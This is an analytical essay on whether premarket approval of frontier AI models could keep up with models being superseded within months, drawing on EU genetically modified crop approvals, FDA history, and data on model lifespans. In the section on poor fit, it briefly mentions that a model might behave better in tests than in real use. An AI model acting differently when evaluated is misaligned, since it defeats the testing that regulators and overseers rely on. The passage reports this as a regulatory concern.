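# Approval lag when frontier AI models are superseded within months

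## The argument that slow approval cannot keep up with frontier AI

Premarket approval is a rule that a product may not go on sale, or into general use, until a public authority has seen evidence about it and given permission. For a new medicine, a company tests a compound on animals and then on people, sends the results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and waits for an answer. The company bears the burden of proof, so the regulator can refuse permission if it isn't convinced that the product is safe enough. Under most other kinds of regulation, a product stays on sale unless an authority, or an injured customer in court, shows that something is wrong with it.

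American drug law moved from inspecting medicines after they went on sale to reviewing them beforehand. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines already on the market and remove bad ones. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, tells this story as a warning. In 1938 Congress responded by requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before sale, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse. Amendments in 1962 also required firms to prove that a drug works, and lengthened the period to 180 days.

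In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A requirement only to report test results, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, doesn't meet this definition because the firm's permission to proceed doesn't depend on the report.

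A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, like the most advanced language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such models are expensive to develop, and some of their abilities could help an attacker as much as an ordinary user. A model can lose this status without changing if a newer one supersedes it, either by taking the lead in capability or by becoming the model its developer mainly offers.

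Critics of AI approval point to the European Union's treatment of genetically modified crops as a precedent. Developers need EU authorisation for these crops, and a decision can take years. *Politicizing the Precautionary Principle* (Aerni, 2019) traces the governing directive of 2001 to widespread public concern. *The Deadlock in European GM Crop Authorisations as a Wicked Problem* (Mampuys, 2021) describes the process as deadlocked. *Political Influences on Biotechnology-based Innovation for European Agriculture* (Mastroeni, Mittra and Tait, 2019) describes how politics and the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible harm before the science is settled, strained decisions that should have followed evidence. Harsher criticism comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, whose *Prospects for Transatlantic Cooperation*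 calls the rules obsolete and useless for safety, and from a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog (2026), which faults the EU for undervaluing new information and ignoring forgone benefits. Slowness is only part of this complaint, but it is the part that looks worst if the same treatment is applied to a technology that changes faster than crops do.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

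1. A government approval regime for AI would take years to decide on a model.
2. Newer models supersede a frontier model within months.
3. Each new model needs a new approval.
4. Developers and users will not wait.

Therefore approvals will be obsolete when they come, or people will evade the requirement.

The first premise concerns approval lag, the calendar time from submission of an application to the final decision, including the time the regulator spends waiting for the applicant's answers. The premise holds only if whatever makes European crop decisions slow would also slow AI regulation. Premarket approval is not inherently slow. *Certified Safe* reports that FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug, and the original statutory deadline, as noted, was 60 days. A drug can take many years to reach the market, but much of that time is spent on clinical trials, and Carpenter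 and Ezell point out that the main cost of this kind of regulation lies in the required experiments, not the agency's decision. People who say that approval "takes years" may be counting the trials. The crop record provides little evidence about whether testing an AI model would take a similar amount of time.

Carpenter (2024), who has spent much of his academic career studying the FDA, gave early support to the second premise. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft that preceded his paper with Ezell, he remarked that the frontier would move past models such as GPT-4 in several years "or even several months". But people can keep using a model for a good while after it is overtaken, and an approval would still cover that use. The premise supports the conclusion only if being overtaken makes the model, or the evidence about it, no longer worth a decision.

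Premise 3 holds if a permit covers a single version and the evidence about that version counts for nothing when the next arrives. It fails, at least in part, if a permit can cover a family of models or if a regulator can carry findings over to new versions. Carpenter shows why it is hard to define what counts as a new product. Developers can alter a model with little computing power by low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. If every altered model counts as a product, the number of products could grow enormously, and inspectors who spread their attention over all of them will miss more of the dangerous ones. If the definition is narrow, some models that deserve scrutiny will escape it. The broad definition also affects the first premise, since a regulator with a longer queue will probably be slower.

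The last premise, about developers' behaviour, requires either that early release be worth more than the expected penalty for breaking the approval rule (evasion), or that developers can escape review while keeping to the letter of the rule (avoidance). *Certified Safe* concedes that a firm might secretly use an unapproved model internally, or release a different model from the one regulators examined. But Carpenter and Ezell describe an incentive for drug companies to comply. The newest drugs earn the most, so even a profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill for products it has not yet submitted. Frontier developers may have a similar incentive because of premise 2. The faster models lose their lead, the more a developer's income depends on the next permit. This incentive would not restrain a developer abroad or one with no next model to submit.

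Premise 1 is stronger than the argument needs. If a model leads for five months, a ten-month review outlasts that lead just as a three-year review would. Defenders of approval therefore can't answer the argument just by showing that AI reviews would take months.

The "obsolete" half of the conclusion, though, depends mostly on premise 4 or on competition from outside the regime, and much less than it first appears on the comparison between lag and model life. Suppose that developers finish a new model every six months, each review takes ten months, the agency can handle two reviews at once, and everyone obeys the rules. Every model then reaches the public ten months late, and the public loses whatever good it would have done in that time and is spared whatever harm. But the approval is not obsolete in that market, because the model's successor is still under review and nothing newer is lawfully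 available for another six months. The approval becomes obsolete if people can get a newer model without approval, perhaps from another country, or if the evidence has aged, for example because attackers have since found methods that the tests did not include.

### Who has proposed approval, and how long it would take

The idea reached the US Senate in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell report that Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, recommended an FDA-like regime for AI that would evaluate large-scale deployment and balance risks against benefits. *Certified Safe* describes further support. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that his company favoured risk assessment before deployment and licensing of the kind common in safety-critical industries. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, asked for a licensing regime that would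 require guarantees of security before anyone deploys a model. In September of that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework under which a licence would depend on risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and a regulator could audit applicants. None of these statements, as the two works quote them, specifies how long the review would take.

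*Certified Safe* describes an approval procedure in the most detail. The process would be modelled mainly on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of new aircraft types and run by a new agency inside the Department of Energy. It would cover any model that its developer plans to train with more than some large amount of computation. Before training, the developer would need an authorisation that sets the training timeline, the expected growth in capability and the security measures. During training, which would be monitored, the agency and the developer would together write a list of requirements for release and plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would perform the experiments and the agency would check them. A model that passed would receive a card stating the conditions under which it may operate.

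Under this design, the first application comes before the model exists, so the time from application to final decision would include the training run. That time could be long even though the finished model might wait only for the last stage. If lag is measured from the first filing, such a regime could confirm premise 1 while delaying release by much less than the measured lag.

Nobody quoted here asked for an AI review that lasts years. The years in premise 1 come from the crop precedent. *Certified Safe* claims speed as one of the merits of its scheme, because a computation threshold would filter out all but the most capable models, leaving the agency with few applications that it could handle quickly. Premise 1 is therefore a forecast about how approval would work out, not a description of anyone's plan. It could still be true, because an agency can deliver something very different from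 what a regime's advocates ask for.

The weak point in the case for speed is its expectation of a short queue. *Certified Safe* itself warns that better algorithms could let many firms past the threshold, until the number of simultaneous applications becomes unmanageable. To show how fast this can happen, it compares Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that it ranks as the best of 2021, with Mistral-7B, which had 7 billion parameters and outperformed Gopher on a standard test by late 2023. As algorithms improve, a regulator would have to either lower its threshold and review many more models or miss some capable ones.

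### A different objection: poor fit

Among academics, Carpenter and Ezell have looked most closely at whether approval suits frontier AI. They think it would be a poor fit if simply applied, but review lag is not among their reasons. They ask what has made approval workable for medicines and whether frontier AI has it too.

A medicine is a fixed molecule, so evidence from thousands of patients who took it adds up. An AI model can keep changing as downstream companies retrain it, connect it to tools or build it into other software, and each change can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell add that a new model with much the same design and data as an old one might not count as new. Drug companies are also well known to their regulator and have whole departments for dealing with it, whereas the AI industry is young and a firm that deploys a model may know little about how another firm built it.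 Unlike an unsold drug, an unreleased model can also pose a risk because a thief can copy it, which raises the question of whether approval should begin with training.

Carpenter and Ezell worry most about testing. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, and statisticians can estimate how often a drug causes it. Frontier AI may involve what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can attach probabilities to the harms, and there may be harms nobody has thought of. Adversarial testing helps, but testers look for what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell note that the financial stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

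Enforcement is also difficult. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Even the FDA struggles to make companies comply. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners can probably detect it, but a developer can still move to a country with laxer rules.

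Carpenter and Ezell name enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest impediments. Both problems would remain even if the agency decided within a week. The lack of indicators may also add to the lag, since a regulator without agreed tests has reason to keep asking the applicant for more evidence. Premise 1 could come true this way without anyone intending it.

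They do not rule out approval, but recommend learning in stages, starting with registration and the reporting of test results and incidents, then using the findings to decide whether a veto would work. Carpenter suggests that a registration scheme could reveal, for example, how often unauthorised development is discovered and what each additional reporting requirement costs. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. In that time the FDA came to accept surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as tumour growth that stand in for survival, so it can judge many drugs without waiting for the final outcome. Surrogate endpoints are about the closest their paper comes to a remedy for slow approval.

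Europe began with weaker rules on medicines than the United States and moved towards the stricter American ones, which also surprised people who expected regulators to compete by lowering standards. Carpenter and Ezell do see a serious difficulty with going step by step, because the worst harms might occur before regulators have learned the lessons.

### Other uses of the crop precedent

People also compare AI with genetically modified crops for reasons other than approval lag. *Genetically Modified Organisms*, an essay subtitled "A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance", opens with a description that could fit either technology. A long-awaited invention reaches the market with American public and private funding. Most scientists and policy elites think it is safe, some commentators warn that misuse could cause a planet-wide catastrophe, and science fiction has already cast it as the villain.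 This opening compares how societies receive the two technologies and does not discuss how long regulators take. Two technologies can raise the same hopes and fears even if their products become outdated at very different rates, so a claim about obsolete approvals needs evidence beyond this similarity.

*Go Mobilize*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds encouragement in the same history. It draws lessons from the European protests against genetically modified crops for a campaign to pause AI development. It notes that small protests won outsized press coverage and that a few trigger events were crucial in turning Europe towards more regulation. Someone who wants a pause has little reason to see a long approval lag as a failing of the European rules.

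## Approval lag: why EU reviews of genetically modified crops take years

Critics and regulators often measure delays in European crop approvals differently, and premise 1 looks stronger or weaker depending on the measure. Approval lag is the calendar time from application to final decision. It includes weeks when nobody at the authority is working on the file, but not the years of field trials and laboratory work before the application.

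The legal deadline for assessing the safety of a genetically modified crop in the EU does not count all the time that passes. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) should finish its assessment in six months if the file has all the necessary information, according to its guide for companies, *Genetically modified organisms (GMOs) application procedure*. When EFSA asks for more, it stops the clock until the applicant answers. The six months also start only after EFSA has checked that the file is complete. EFSA received an application for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape on 24 May 2012 and declared it valid on 4 December, according to *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape 73496 for food and feed uses*. The same check took about four months for another oilseed rape, according to *Assessment of genetically modified oilseed rape MON 94100*.

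EFSA might spend four months checking a file and two months reading it, then ask for a study that takes the applicant a year to deliver, and finish four months after receiving it. The lag so far would be 22 months, but EFSA would still have met its six-month deadline, because only the two months of reading and the final four months count toward it.

### From application to permit

A company needs an import permit to sell genetically modified grain in the EU as food or animal feed. It needs a separate cultivation permit, which is much harder to get, before European farmers can plant the crop. People who cite "the EU's rules" as an argument against AI approval tend not to distinguish between the two permits.

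For an import permit, the company applies through a national authority, which passes the application to EFSA. EFSA examines the inserted genes, compares the plant with its conventional counterpart, assesses toxicity and allergy risks, and publishes an opinion. The public then has 30 days to comment. Within three months of receiving the opinion, the European Commission, the EU's executive, must send a draft decision to a standing committee of representatives from the member states. Approving or rejecting the draft takes a qualified majority, which is 55% of the states with 65% of the population. If neither side reaches it, the result is "no opinion", and the Commission can amend the draft or send it within a month to an Appeal Committee, where the member states vote again under similar rules. If they deadlock again, the Commission must decide alone. The European Ombudsman, who investigates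 complaints about EU institutions, noted in a 2016 decision that the law sets no time limit for this step. A permit lasts up to ten years and is renewable.

The steps with a time limit would take about ten months in total if everyone met the deadlines and nobody needed to ask a question. The two votes rarely produce a decision. In a 2015 fact sheet quoted by the Ombudsman, the Commission said the votes had "systematically" ended in no opinion since the system began, which was unique among the thousands of decisions that go through such committees each year. The Commission added that governments sometimes give scientific reasons for abstaining or voting against, but that most of their reasons reflect the political debate at home.

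Approval for cultivation involves an extra step. A national authority first writes its own assessment, which the other member states can challenge, according to the European Commission's *GMO authorisations for cultivation*. If one of them objects on grounds of risk, the Commission asks EFSA for an opinion, and the committee votes follow. Since 2015, a government has also been able to ban cultivation on its own territory after the EU has approved a crop. Under rules the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, the more heavily altered of two categories of gene-edited plants will face the same authorisation requirement, according to WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026).

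### How long the reviews have taken

Much of the published data on approval times comes from industry. *The EU's GM crop conundrum* (Garcia-Alonso, Novillo and colleagues, 2022) reports that import applications took an average of almost five years from submission to EFSA's opinion, against a six-month target, and almost six years to the permit. It reports an average of under two years in Australia, Canada, the United States and Brazil, even where the permit includes cultivation. Five of the six authors work for crop companies or their association, CropLife Europe, and the sixth is a consultant to the association.

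That doesn't make the European numbers wrong. The dates come from EFSA's public register, and members of CropLife Europe then reviewed the data. The analysis excludes certain badly delayed files whose delays might have had causes outside the assessment system, which shortens the average and so weakens the paper's case. The foreign figures come from the industry's database and are harder to check. An earlier industry article, AgroPages' *Increasing timelines for risk assessment of GMOs in EFSA* (2015), gives longer averages for complete approvals: around 25 months in the United States, 27 in Brazil and 30 in Canada. On those figures, six years in Europe is between two and three times as long.

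Comparing five years with six months is somewhat unfair because the five years include the completeness check and every clock-stop, which the six months exclude. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues don't report these periods separately, so their averages can't show how much of the overrun came from EFSA and how much from companies preparing answers.

The European Ombudsman independently reviewed delays after EFSA's opinion, following a complaint from three trade associations about 20 import applications. The associations calculated that the Commission had been about 16 months late, on average, in sending its drafts to the committee. After the Appeal Committee's vote, the Commission took another 3.5 months on average to make a decision, compared with the usual one month between 2011 and 2013. The Commission admitted missing the three-month limit for sending drafts. It explained that officials had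 to translate public comments, give EFSA a month to study them, and consult other departments, sometimes over the summer holidays. The Ombudsman accepted that deadlock among governments put the Commission in a difficult position, but did not accept this as an excuse and found maladministration in both delays.

Newer reviews have been faster. The Commission's *Follow up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2025) gives the full chronology for DP51291, an insect-resistant maize. Corteva, an American seed company, applied for an import permit on 27 January 2023. EFSA gave a favourable opinion on 11 November 2024, the two committees deadlocked on 13 June and 15 July 2025, and the Commission granted the permit on 22 September. The lag was 969 days, or about two years and eight months, of which EFSA's part took 654 days and the political stage 315.

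EFSA took about 25 months to review another Corteva maize, DP910521, according to dates in a similar European Commission (2025) reply. It took about 32 months for a third, DAS1131, based on dates in a European Parliament summary. The political stage can be shorter too. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1822* (European Commission, 2024) permitted the maize DP915635 five and a half months after EFSA's opinion.

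These are a few successful applications, and slower ones from the same years may still be waiting, so they don't establish a new average. They do show that the present system can be faster than "almost six years". Averages of completed applications also leave out those that companies withdrew. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops, reported from EFSA's register that Monsanto withdrew six applications for cultivation in 2013 and DuPont/Pioneer later withdrew two.

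### The case of maize 1507

Pioneer Hi-Bred, another American seed company, applied in Spain on 6 July 2001 to sell maize 1507 for cultivation. The maize resists certain insects and a herbicide. The General Court (2013), which hears companies' complaints against EU institutions, set out the chronology when it ruled on the delay.

Pioneer had to revise the application in December 2002, because a new directive had replaced the old one. In August 2003 the Spanish authority reported no scientific evidence of a risk to health or the environment. Other member states objected, and talks with them ended without agreement in May 2004. The Commission then turned to EFSA, which took eight months to reach the same conclusion as the Spanish authority, in January 2005.

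The first committee vote came on 25 February 2009, more than four years after that opinion. In the meantime the Commission had held a technical meeting and asked EFSA for two more opinions, both of which confirmed its first findings. The industry association EuropaBio counted 1,452 days before the Commission scheduled the vote, when the limit was three months, according to ISAAA's *Documented Delays in EU Approval of GM Products* (2012). EFSA's three opinions took about 15 months of the more than seven and a half years between application and vote.

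The vote produced no majority, so the law required the Commission to send a proposal "without delay" to the Council, where the governments' ministers meet. The Commission had still not done so when Pioneer sued in April 2010. The Commission argued that it needed time to weigh its options after such a divided vote, that new commissioners were about to take office, and that deciding one case might prejudge a wider debate about growing these crops. The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that the Commission had approved a genetically modified potato in March 2010, while that debate was going on.

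The Commission also relied on EFSA opinions from 2011 and 2012, which recommended changes to the monitoring plan and measures to protect butterflies and moths that the maize was not meant to kill. The court held that the Commission was already in breach by then. It reasoned that new findings will always emerge in a developing field, and that the Commission could not keep requesting opinions "in a dilatory manner" while it waited for them. The court ruled for Pioneer on 26 September 2013.

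Opponents of the maize partly blamed Pioneer. In a written question (European Parliament, 2013), a member of the European Parliament complained that EFSA had not considered the risks linked to the herbicide and that Pioneer had "simply refused" to revise its application. Pioneer did refuse, telling the Commission that its monitoring plan already followed EFSA's recommendations, and the court found that the Commission had no power to halt the procedure on that ground. So there was an unresolved scientific disagreement after 2011, but it can't explain the four years before the first vote, when every opinion had been favourable.

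The ruling obliged the Commission to act on the application, which it passed to the ministers on 6 November 2013 (Agence Europe, *Commission places MON 1507 maize issue before Council*, 2013). Pioneer still got no permit. When the member states voted again in January 2017, 13 voted against, 8 voted in favour and 7 abstained, by GMWatch's count. In the Appeal Committee that March, 30% of the vote was in favour and 47% against, so there was again no qualified majority (Farmers Weekly, *GM maize cultivation blocked again by Brussels*).

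Since then the application has needed only the Commission's decision. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* argues that the rules ultimately require the Commission to follow EFSA and approve. Meunier (2024), in *Through its silence, the European Commission has been keeping Mon810 maize authorised*, considers the Commission free to approve or refuse. Under either reading, the Commission has no deadline. Meunier writes for Inf'OGM, a French watchdog critical of these crops. His article, updated in March 2026, lists the application as still pending, more than 24 years after Pioneer filed it.

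The same maize has an import permit. When the permit came up for renewal in 2017, the two committees deadlocked as usual, and the European Commission (2018) told Parliament that it saw no reason to withdraw its decision to renew. The governments were no more united about importing the maize than about growing it, but the Commission was willing to break the deadlock only for imports.

### Where the time goes

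Most of the delay in EU import approvals comes while EFSA is assessing the file. The political stage that follows takes about one year of the six-year total in the industry's averages, and it took about a third of the time for DP51291.

One reason is that EFSA and the Commission have kept adding to the evidence they require. According to AgroPages, the average assessment took under two years in 2006 and more than five in 2014, a period in which EFSA published 16 new guidance documents. EFSA often applied new requirements to applications it was already reviewing, so companies could not know when they applied what evidence they would eventually need. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues blame a 2013 regulation in particular, which made a long list of studies compulsory whatever the crop or the inserted trait. Against EFSA's own advice, the list included a 90-day feeding study in rats for each plant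 with a single insertion, which EU-funded research later found unnecessary. The list also affects successors made by crossing two approved plants to combine their traits, because EFSA assesses them as new products. It has sometimes rejected feeding studies that it accepted for the parent plants because the required method had since changed.

The Commission wrote the 2013 regulation partly to persuade member states to trust EFSA's assessments and vote in line with them. The votes hardly changed, but the extra studies remained. Many politicians want still more evidence. In October 2025 Parliament objected to the permit for DP51291, arguing among other things that EFSA had not properly assessed the herbicides farmers would use with the maize or the toxicity of a novel insecticidal protein. By its own count, Parliament had adopted 36 objections to such permits in its eighth term and 38 in its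 ninth (European Parliament, 2025). Some critics think EFSA asks for too much evidence and others think it asks for too little, but only the second group has any influence over the votes.

EFSA also sends companies questions. Garcia-Alonso and colleagues say there are always several rounds, often about compliance with a prescribed method rather than safety. Meunier (2014), in *GMO authorisation in the EU*, also says the procedure can stall during exchanges between EFSA and applicants. Neither gives a figure for how long companies take to answer.

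The EU also requires approval for "novel foods", which people in the Union did not eat to any significant degree before May 1997, and EFSA assesses them under a separate procedure. In *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation in the European Union*, Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025), who work for the food-business company FoodChain ID, used EFSA's public records to analyse 292 applications from 2018 to 2024. For the 91 applications on which EFSA had published an opinion, the average time from submission to publication was 937 days. The full lag was longer because the Commission and member states still had to make their decision.

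On average, checking that the file was valid and complete took the first 299 days. The scientific evaluation took another 629 days, during which EFSA sent an average of 2.7 requests for more data. Applicants took about 130 days to answer each request and 353 days in all. Subtracting those 353 days leaves about 276 for EFSA, almost exactly the nine months the law allows. EFSA exceeded its limit in only 26% of cases. Publication added 48 days.

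Applicants spent 353 days answering EFSA's questions, but industry and regulators dispute whether those questions were necessary, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the applicants caused the delay. Le Bloch and colleagues think that many requests arose because companies had left information out, and that others may reflect EFSA's caution. Their figures show that a law ordering EFSA to work faster could affect only about 509 days, a little over half of the total: 185 for the completeness check, 276 for the evaluation and 48 for publication. The study probably understates the problem, because 107 applications were still under evaluation and 62 had not passed the completeness check. EFSA finished 22 novel-food assessments in 2023 against a target of 42. At that rate it would need almost five years to clear the files already under evaluation.

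### Which causes would recur with AI

People who cite GM crops to predict that AI approval will take years are mostly relying on deadlock among EU governments, because maize 1507 and the other famous cases are applications to grow crops. A national agency that decides on its own, like the FDA, doesn't have to wait for governments to vote. The EU could create such a vote for AI if it gave member states a say over individual models. It has not found a way to remove the vote for crops. The Commission proposed new rules for the Appeal Committee in 2017, but Parliament and the governments never adopted them, and the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Skipping a step to save time is also risky, since the potato that the Commission approved in March 2010 lost its permit three years later because the Commission had broken procedural rules (General Court of the European Union, *The General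 Court has annulled the Commission's decisions*, 2013).

Political reluctance could slow an AI regulator even without a formal vote, as it seems to have slowed the review of maize 1507 in the years between EFSA's first opinion and the committee vote. An official who doesn't want to decide can ask for another study, and with AI there would nearly always be a defensible reason to ask, since researchers keep finding new ways to misuse models. The General Court held that new science doesn't justify withholding a decision, because a permit holder has to update its file when new risks emerge. An AI agency could adopt the same principle, but a company might need years in court to enforce it.

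Growing requirements seem the most likely of these causes to recur with frontier AI. EFSA kept adding documents even though it could compare genetically modified crops with conventional ones. Carpenter and Ezell find no established indicators of catastrophic risk for frontier AI, so a regulator would be writing the tests while the first applications came in. It could avoid some of the delay by judging each application by the requirements in force on the day of submission, but it would then miss whatever testers had learned since.

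Rounds of questions would also recur, but each should be much shorter. A crop company needs another growing season to repeat a field trial, and a 90-day feeding study can't be shortened. A developer can rerun automated tests on a model in days, though experiments with human volunteers, such as a trial of whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, would take longer.

The novel-food figures allow a rough estimate of how much time faster replies from developers would save. If an AI agency worked just as EFSA does on novel foods, but developers answered each request in two weeks, the 353 days of waiting would shrink to about 38, and the average would fall from 937 days to about 620. If the opening checks also took one month instead of ten, about a year would remain, most of it for the agency's own assessment. Even with both changes, an AI review on the European model would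 probably take around a year if there were no political deadlock. That is much shorter than the reviews of genetically modified crops, but still longer than a lead of a few months.

The rule for what happens when an authority fails to decide matters as much as how fast it works. A company with a new crop has no permit until the Commission acts, so Pioneer's insect-resistant maize stays out of European fields. But when a company applies to renew a permit, EU law keeps the old one valid until the Commission decides. Monsanto's MON810, also an insect-resistant maize, received a ten-year cultivation permit in 1998, and the company applied to renew it in 2007. The Commission has never decided, so the permit remains in force. Meunier points out that if the Commission did renew it, the decision would rest on a dossier from 2007. An AI law that set a deadline but didn't say what happens when it is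 missed would leave open whether a model could be on the market while its review continued.

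## How long a frontier model lasts, compared with a crop

If an AI review on the European pattern took about a year, critics could be right or wrong to say that it had outlasted the model, depending on which of three lifespans they meant. Time at the frontier runs from a model's release until another model shows higher measured capability. Time as the main product runs from release until the developer releases a replacement in the same line. Time in service runs from release until users can no longer reach the model. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, has no end of service.

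### Time at the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has measured how long each leading model kept the top score on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median and mean tenures were both about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led longest in that period, for 98 days. The 12 shortest leads averaged a little over five weeks.

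The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Epoch AI needs many because models tend to reach the ceiling of any one benchmark within one to three years. It fits all the scores together so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. Some results come from developers, who may publish only their best, and Epoch tries to reduce this bias by running its own tests and adding independent leaderboards. New results can also change old scores. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, has 138.81 points in one Epoch table and 140.85 in another.

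Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or slightly less than two points in the seven weeks that a model typically stays on top. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that changes at the top now come faster but bring smaller gains.

A model can lose the lead in this count to one that scores only slightly higher, because Epoch treats any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top. GPT-5 lost its lead after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, although their scores are 150.00 and 150.48 and Epoch's uncertainty range for each is about 147 to 157. In June 2026, a similarly small gap kept GPT-5.5 Pro in front, with 161.29 to the 161.00 of Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5. Epoch says several tenures would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes.

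A model has the highest score for about seven weeks, but it stays nearly as good as the best for longer. The index also averages many skills, so a model in third place overall could be the best at finding security flaws in software. A safety regulator would care more about that than about the ranking.

### Time as the main product

A developer's main product changes almost as often. Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic released eight models in its Opus line, from Opus 4 to Opus 5.5. The gaps between releases ranged from 42 to 111 days, with a median of 70. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 at intervals of four to fourteen weeks.

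Google has moved even faster in its cheaper Flash line. It released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, 3.6 in July, 3.7 in August and 3.8 on 2 September, 20 days after 3.7, according to Google's release notes for developers. On 13 October it introduced Gemini 4 Argon as its most capable model. Four weeks later it described Gemini 4 Carbon in much the same way, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's announcements.

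This length is the hardest of the three to measure, because a company can have several main products at once. When Claude Fable 5 arrived, it outscored Anthropic's newest Opus model, but Anthropic kept releasing Opus models for customers who wanted them. The length can also differ between a developer's own app and its API, the interface through which other companies build a model into their software. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and scheduled it to leave ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months later, but kept it in the API, so companies that had built products on it could continue using it.

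### Time in service

Developers publish retirement dates so customers can prepare. Below, "end of service" means the date when the developer's own API stops running the model, even if requests to the old name then go to a newer model.

| Model | Released | End of service | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | about 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
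| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | due 22 January 2027 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 20 November 2024 | due 14 January 2027 | about 26 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | due 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | ChatGPT: due 14 October 2026; API: no date announced | under 6 months in ChatGPT; longer in the API |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 16 months |
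| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | due 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks |

Apart from Google's two newest entries, these models stay in service for one to just over two years. GPT-5 led Epoch's index for 61 days and will have served API customers for 491, about eight times as long. GPT-5.5 should stay in the API until at least mid-May 2027, almost 13 months after release. OpenAI had not announced its retirement as of 18 November 2026, and the company promises six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster.

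Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, one year after release, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. Google also sets earliest dates, but its practice has been less predictable. In June 2026 Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October as the earliest end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In September Google restricted the model to people who had already used it, but said it was not deprecated and would run "until further notice". Google gave notice on 2 November and ended the service on 1 December.

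The table may make service lives look shorter than they are, because a recent model has an end date only if its developer is retiring it early. Argon and Gemini 3.7 Flash are in the table because Google replaced them after two months. Claude Opus 4.6, released eight months before Argon, has no end date yet.

Other sellers set their own retirement dates. T-Systems, a German IT company that offers several developers' models, lists 30 November 2026 in its *Scheduled for Retirement* as the last day for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic will keep until at least July 2027. Amazon's and Google's cloud services also set their own dates for some of the Claude models they sell. A regulator who wanted to know whether a model was still in use would have to ask every seller.

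Retirement may not end a model's use. Anthropic withdraws old models mainly to free capacity for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* mentions the cost and complexity of maintaining public access. The company keeps the parameters and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

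A seller's retirement date has very little effect on how long an open-weight model can be used. The T-Systems list also includes GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. T-Systems can stop hosting it, but anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running it indefinitely, and neither Z.ai nor a government can recall the copies.

### What lasts in a crop

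Critics who contrast AI with crops usually have a long-lived crop in mind, such as MON 810 maize, which farmers in Spain and Portugal still grow 28 years after it received its EU permit. A typical leading model holds its place for seven weeks, so the maize has lasted about 200 times as long.

But MON 810 is a transformation event, not a variety of maize. It is a single insertion of genes into one plant, from which breeders have since produced many varieties by ordinary crossing. Farmers buy varieties, each with its own yield, height and ripening time, and seed companies replace them when breeders develop better ones. In a competitive market for maize seed, this happens every few years. Five years is a reasonable round figure, though popular varieties last longer, and farmers who save seed can keep growing a wheat or soybean variety well after the seed company has dropped it. At five years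 each, MON 810 would have lasted through five generations of varieties.

The event has a long life, but a maize variety goes out of date, though more slowly than an AI model. A variety is on sale for five years and GPT-5 will have been in service for 16 months, a ratio of a little under four to one. The ratio of 200 comes from comparing the longest life among crops with the shortest among AI models.

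MON 810 also makes events look longer-lived than they are as a group. Its permit has lasted this long partly because its renewal stalled, so the permit's age is weak evidence of demand for the maize. Other events have disappeared much sooner. Spanish farmers started planting Bt176, another insect-resistant maize, in 1998 and stopped in the mid-2000s. Pests can become resistant to an event's toxin, and companies often move to newer events or combine several in one plant.

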